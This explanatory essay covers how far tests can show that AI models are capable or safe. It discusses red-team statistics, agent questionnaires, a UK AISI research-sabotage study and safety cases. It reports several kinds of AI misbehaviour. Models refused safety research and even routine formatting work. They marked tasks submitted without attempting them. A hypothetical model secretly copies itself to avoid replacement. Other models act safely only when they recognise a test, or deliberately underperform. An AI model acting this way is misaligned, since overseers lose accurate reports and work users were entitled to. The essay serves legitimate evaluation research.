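An evaluator who can't prove a claim can look for the inputs most likely to refute it. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows the value of this in simple simulated worlds. In one, an agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to collect a reward. The floor is sand when the reward is on the left and grass when it is on the right. Two agents each find the reward about 99% of the time, so more trials of this kind can't show whether an agent is following the reward or the floor.

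The researchers then moved the reward in half of the trials without changing the floor. One agent still went to the reward 99.6% of the time. The other found it only about half the time, because it was choosing its direction by the floor. Pfungst had exposed Clever Hans in the same way.

In another of their worlds, the reward can be anywhere in a room. An agent trained only with rewards in the southern part succeeded in 96.5% of the usual tests, which also put the reward there. The researchers couldn't test every position, so they divided the room into four parts and tested the agent with the reward in each. It succeeded 98.6% of the time in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

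Searches can also be adaptive, with each result guiding the next test. Suppose a model gets 587 + 646 wrong. The evaluator could try 587 + 640, 587 + 606 and 187 + 646, which remove the carry from the units, tens and hundreds columns respectively. If the model gets all three right, the evaluator has good reason to suspect triple carries and can test more of them.

Software testers automate a similar process in black-box checking. A program builds a simple description of a system from its responses so far and checks whether a system matching that description could break a rule. If it could, the program tries the same inputs on the real system. If the real system breaks the rule too, the program has found a bug; otherwise, it corrects its description. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) cites an earlier study of an elevator system, where finding bugs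 this way took 0.003% to 7% of the time needed to learn the system completely. But if the program finds no bug, the tester can't be sure the system is correct without a strong assumption, such as a limit on how many internal states the system has.

Both kinds of search depend on what the evaluator thinks to vary. Déletang and colleagues say that it can be much harder to find out what is misleading an agent than to find out that something is. An evaluator who moved the reward but never thought to vary the floor would know that the agent had failed, but not why.

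### What does an unsuccessful search show?

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, as summarised in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have revealed a flaw if there were one. The number of tests a model passes matters less than the chance that a flawed model would have failed them.

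A test can therefore be severe for one flaw and almost worthless for another. The table gives the chance that a test would expose each of two flaws in a model that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 999. The last column assumes that the model gets only one pair wrong, and that this pair is equally likely to be any of the million possible pairs.

| Test | Model fails on every triple carry | Model fails on one pair |
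|---|---|---|
| 300 different random sums | over 99.99% | 0.03% |
| 300 different sums of numbers below 500 | 0% | 0.03% |
| One sum with a triple carry | 100% | 0.0001% |
| All million sums | 100% | 100% |

For ruling out failure on triple carries, one well-chosen sum is as good as 300 random ones.

Coston builds a severe test for algorithms that predict things about people. For example, a university may want to know whether an admissions algorithm predicts success in the programme or merely the applicant's gender or race. The test compares how well the algorithm predicts each of these, and she designed it so that an algorithm with this flaw is unlikely to pass. In her example, the algorithm passed the test for gender but not the one for race. A failure is inconclusive, because a sound algorithm can also fail if the data are too limited to show the difference.

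For most searches of language models, nobody knows how likely the search was to find a flaw. One way to estimate this is to plant flaws and count how many the search finds, much as EngTrace's reviewers received some deliberately faulty templates. Cao and Wang ran a similar check after they examined 36 candidates for a rival explanation of T5's success and none passed. They built three models in which they knew that a representation of one of the three relevant types was a cause, and their search found it in every model. This makes their negative result more convincing for that type, but they had no such check for the other two types.

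Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so a search that finds every planted flaw could still miss real ones. Wu and colleagues' theorem also implies that no black-box search that leaves most inputs untried is severe for every possible flaw, even if each result guides the next test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but finds that examining the model's internals can overcome these limits under certain assumptions.

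### Narrowing the claim to what the evidence covers

When none of this evidence is strong enough, the evaluator can make a narrower claim. For example, if a model always gives the same answer to the same question and got all 500,500 sums up to 999 right, the evaluator can claim that it will always get those sums right in the tested wording. A developer could then send all other sums to a calculator.

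Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that success on a fixed family of tasks shows only that the system solved those tasks. To support a claim about a broader ability, he says, a benchmark must distinguish a system that has the ability from one that gets the same answers in another way. He adds that researchers should reject his approach if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. A customer whose requests all fall within the tested family may not need to know which kind of system they have.

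A narrow claim is more useful when a few inputs account for most of the use. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot. Many people will ask it the price of a monthly pass, so the agency needs that answer to be right, and it doesn't matter whether the model memorised it. He also cites a count of Reddit posts that totalled 4.2 billion words and used 3.46 million different ones. The most common 1,000 words made up nearly three-quarters of the total, the most common 10,000 nearly 93%, and the most common 100,000 nearly 99%.

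A developer of software that reads such posts aloud could therefore check its pronunciation of 10,000 words and make a claim about nearly 93% of the words it will read. This assumes that future posts use words in similar proportions and that the software pronounces each word the same way in every sentence. The claim would not cover the other 3.45 million distinct words, which include most rare names and technical terms. Whole prompts to a general-purpose assistant repeat far less often than single words, so checking 10,000 prompts would cover much less of the assistant's use.

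## Can tests support a general claim that a model behaves safely?

A capability test is about what a model can do, while a test of safe behaviour is about what it will do when it has the chance to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call the latter a propensity. For example, a model may know how to make a bioweapon but have no propensity to tell anyone.

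One success shows that a model can do something at least once. But a claim that a model behaves safely covers every situation in which it might do harm, so one serious failure can refute the claim.

Tests are also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a set of computer-security tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of those flaws with one attempt at each and 100% with several.

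Researchers sometimes test for dangerous propensities with a honeypot, a situation in which a model seems able to do harm without anyone noticing. A model that does harm in a honeypot has shown the propensity, but a model that does no harm may be safe or may have recognised the test.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by making a weaker claim, for example that the model gives a harmful answer to at most one in 1,000 requests of a stated kind. One harmful answer doesn't refute that claim. Random tests that produce no harmful answers put an upper bound on the rate, as they did for sums, but the bound holds only under the conditions of the test.

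### How much does a clean red-team test show?

Red-teamers try to make a model behave harmfully. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for using red-team results to predict how the model will behave in deployment. There must be enough tests to tell a safer model from a more dangerous one, the test inputs must represent those the model will receive in use, and good behaviour must carry over to untested inputs.

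To work out how many tests are enough, Kaur compares two possibilities: the model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of requests, or to only half that share. If *n* independent tests produce no harmful answer, the evaluator divides the probability of this result under the first possibility by its probability under the second:

Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. If *p* is 1%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result (Λ ≈ 0.07). If *p* is 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely to do so (Λ ≈ 0.77), so a clean result hardly helps the evaluator decide which model they have.

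| What the evaluator wants from a clean result | Tests if *p* is 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely from the safer model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance from the more dangerous model | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| 10 times as likely from the safer model | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times as likely from the safer model | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

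The row an evaluator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model seemed equally likely to be dangerous or safe before the test, Kaur's rule requires the last row.

Kaur uses 100,000 independent tests as an example of a feasible limit. With that many, a clean result is less than twice as likely from the safer model if *p* is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such rare harms, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. An evaluator could have enough computing power to exceed that limit, since Angell and colleagues sampled about three million answers from one small model. But those answers came from only 313 requests, so they amount to far fewer than three million independent tests.

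Kaur also calculates whether eight existing test sets are large enough to show that one model is safer than another. If the true harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the improvement would range from 14.9% with the 250 items in XSTest to 59.3% with the 2,100 in SafetyBench. For AdvBench it would be 22.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, an evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts per model.

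These percentages don't measure the quality of each set, because Kaur assumes the harm rates and only the number of items differs between the sets in the calculation. The sets also measure different things. XSTest's 250 items are safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

Kaur concludes that a test with no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than a test with one. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong. But in this example both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%. We would expect about five harmful answers at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so seeing only one makes the lower rate more likely. This reasoning suits a claim about rates. It isn't reassuring if a single harmful answer could cause a catastrophe, because the relevant claim is then that the model never gives one.

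On the second condition, Kaur compared the prompts in the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 questions from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

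The third condition often fails too, because a model can learn to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm. Angell and colleagues' rewritten requests are an example.

Developers' reports often omit the numbers needed for any of these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 said that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and it didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

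Skilled red-teamers can learn more from fewer tests by adapting each request to the model's last answer. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one test because the requests aren't independent. In an invented example, a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against a dangerous model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. Failure is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the dangerous one. But if the campaign has an 85% chance of succeeding against the acceptable model, failure is only 1.5 times as likely. A high success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a red-team method informative.

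An evaluator can estimate the first of these chances by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, much like planting flaws to see whether a search finds them. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models like this but almost never report how often their tests succeed on these models.

### Do a model's answers show how an agent will act?

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such questionnaires don't show how an AI agent will behave. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so it can act over many steps.

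A questionnaire can support a broad claim about an agent's safety only if the model's answers match what it would do inside a scaffold and its behaviour in some situations carries over to the other relevant ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the first assumption with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that a new version will take over tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. A real agent might have to infer the same facts from a cheerful company email, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. It would then have to put together a series of actions rather than choose between two answers. Each action might look harmless, and the agent would have to adjust them as it saw the results.

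Several studies suggest that a model that behaves safely in chat may not do so when it acts as an agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models acting as agents often carried out harmful requests that they usually refused in a chat. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

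Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, and some of it is irrelevant. For example, they cite a scaffold that raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that a scaffold can make a model more capable but not that the model's propensities have changed. The study by Jung and colleagues discussed earlier is more relevant, because it found that models' rankings on psychological questionnaires didn't match their rankings by behaviour.

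Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about the second assumption apply to tests of agents as well as to questionnaires. A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because it behaves in much the same way on roads where nobody has tested it. We can't assume this about an agent, whose behaviour is far more complex. A few serious departures from good behaviour may also change whether we judge the agent safe overall. They conclude that present evidence doesn't justify generalising across more than a trivial range of situations.

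Tests seem able to support claims about an agent's average behaviour. An evaluator who can draw situations at random from an agent's actual work can estimate its failure rate in that work without assuming that the situations are alike. General claims are harder to support when nobody can sample the relevant situations, as when an agent has not yet been given the power to do serious harm.

### Four models with a chance to sabotage research

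*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on agents running Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to do safety research badly on purpose. An assistant that did this undetected could weaken the safeguards on later models.

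A second model, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran the tests. It played the user and made up the results of the assistant's actions, such as the contents of a file. If the assistant refused or seemed to suspect a test, the second model could go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.

The researchers built the scenarios by varying four things:

- The goal of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or better at mathematics.
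- The task, such as writing training data or summarising experiments.
- Whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model.
- Whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

A grading model flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Souly and colleagues reviewed some of these and judged each one they reviewed a false alarm, usually because the assistant had a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. They therefore report no confirmed instances of sabotage.

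Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 did refuse frequently, mostly when the research concerned safety. They sometimes objected that self-preservation can be legitimate, or that an AI system shouldn't help to train itself without human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format some text for the study itself, so the refusals aren't confined to simulations.

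An open refusal isn't sabotage, because the user knows that the assistant hasn't done the work. But it limits what the test can show, since an assistant that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. When working alone, the two models also often used the tool for submitting finished work without attempting the task. Souly and colleagues discuss this as a form of refusal, but a company that relied on the tool to know when work was finished might disagree, because it would wrongly believe the task was done.

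The parts of a checkable claim set out earlier show how far these results reach.

| Part of the claim | What the study supports |
|---|---|
| System | The four tested versions, in the software used for the tests |
| Covered cases | Simulated research tasks built from the same goals and activities |
| Conditions | Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user, free to retry after a refusal |
| Outcome | Sabotage that the grader flags and a human reviewer confirms |
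| Period | Until the developer changes the version |
| Quantifier | An average over the designed scenarios, which aren't a random sample of real research |
| Tolerated failure rate | Unknown, because the study's text doesn't give the number of runs |

The data support at most the claim that, in simulated research tasks of the kinds tested, these versions of the four models seldom or never commit sabotage that this grader and these reviewers would detect. A reader who knew the number of runs could replace "seldom" with an upper bound on how often it happens.

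Even then, the bound would apply only to detected sabotage. Suppose 300 runs gave the assistant a real opportunity, and the test catches half of all sabotage. With no confirmed cases, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 2%, compared with 1% if the test caught all sabotage. Souly and colleagues don't report running the test on a model known to commit sabotage, so the share it catches is unknown. They note that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed examples.

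The researchers acknowledge several limits to their tests. A model might commit sabotage only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it, or in response to a trigger the tests didn't include. They tried a limited set of scenarios and didn't test other routes to harm, such as corrupting a company's data.

### When a model can recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, there are two explanations for a clean result. The model may behave well everywhere, or only when it recognises a test. As with Goodman's emeralds, both explanations predict the same results on every test the model recognises, so more of those tests can't show which is correct.

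Suppose a model would sabotage 5% of its real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 300 tests, its chance of passing them all would be about one in five million. That chance would rise to 21% if it recognised 270 of them, because only the other 30 could expose it, and to 100% if it recognised all 300.

Souly and colleagues measured how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. These figures are an imperfect guide to what the models recognised, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and the models that did mention one often carried on as if the situation were real.

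The researchers also asked the Claude models directly to tell tests from real use, partly using a method from Needham and colleagues' 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They took records of AISI staff using a coding assistant and recreated the same tasks in the simulated environment. Given two records, the best model correctly identified which came from a test 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

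The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise. According to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of the Claude results, models could still reliably tell them from ordinary work when asked. Their explanations often mentioned how sensitive the tasks were. Souly and colleagues point out that this wouldn't matter if the assistant's real work were equally sensitive, because the same suspicion would arise in deployment. But companies probably don't yet give models many such tasks, so a sensitive task is some evidence of a test.

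A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't show that it would otherwise have misbehaved. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, however, cite several studies in which models behaved differently when they were aware of being tested. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity to make it act as if it were deployed. Such experiments can help to show whether a model behaved safely because it recognised the test or would have done so anyway.

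### A test result as one premise in a safety case

A developer can combine test results with other evidence in a safety case to support the claim that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It contains claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long used safety cases.

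Suppose a laboratory wants to use an AI assistant in its safety research. It might rely on four premises:

1. In tests, the assistant sabotages at most 1% of tasks.
2. It behaves no worse at work than in the tests.
3. Human reviewers catch at least 90% of any sabotage.
4. The laboratory will repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

If the first three claims are true, at most 0.1% of tasks, or ten in 10,000, will contain sabotage that the reviewers miss. The laboratory then has to argue separately that this rate is acceptable.

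The test results are direct evidence only for the first premise. The second is in doubt if the assistant can recognise tests. The third needs its own study. The 90% figure must also apply to the kind of sabotage this assistant would commit, since reviewers may catch some kinds more easily than others, as in Reynolds's legal example.

The fourth premise may be outside the laboratory's control. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI products depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. Developers also discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, whereas aircraft engineers start from a detailed specification. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating a safety case as new results come in.

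Barnett and Thiergart examine two premises that AI safety cases often use. The first is that a model can't do harm with a capability it hasn't shown in tests. The GPT-4 Turbo example puts this in doubt. The second is that weaker versions of a dangerous capability will appear first and give developers time to act. This fails if the weaker and stronger versions appear together, or if both appear between two rounds of tests.

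### Could better evaluations be enough?

Some researchers think evaluations can provide positive evidence of safety if the methods improve. Kaur considers a clean result strong evidence if a dangerous model would show the harm fairly often, or if the red-team method is good at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest trying the test on models trained to misbehave. If it detects them often enough, across many scaffolds and situations, a pass by another model is stronger evidence of safety. Souly and colleagues think that searching harder for failures, while keeping scenarios realistic, could reveal sabotage that their study may have missed.

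Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle support a claim about misuse by people, but the evaluators would have to be better than any attacker at finding what the model can do. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, as long as nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard.

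Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. It might use abilities that evaluators failed to bring out, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Further training can sometimes reveal skills that a model is hiding, but only if people can supply examples of those skills, which they can't do for abilities beyond their own. A powerful model might also do harm during training or internal use, before the final tests. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that more thorough testing can't remove these limits if evaluators judge models only by their behaviour.

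The disagreement depends largely on whether models trained to misbehave are good stand-ins for a model that has learned to hide its intentions. If they are easier to catch than such a model, a test that catches all of them could still miss it. Kaur makes the same point about red-team methods, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their proposal doesn't deal with a model that chooses its responses to pass the test. A behavioural test alone can't settle the matter, because a model that successfully hides its intentions gets the same results as a safe one. Telling them apart would require other evidence, such as an understanding of the model's internal workings.
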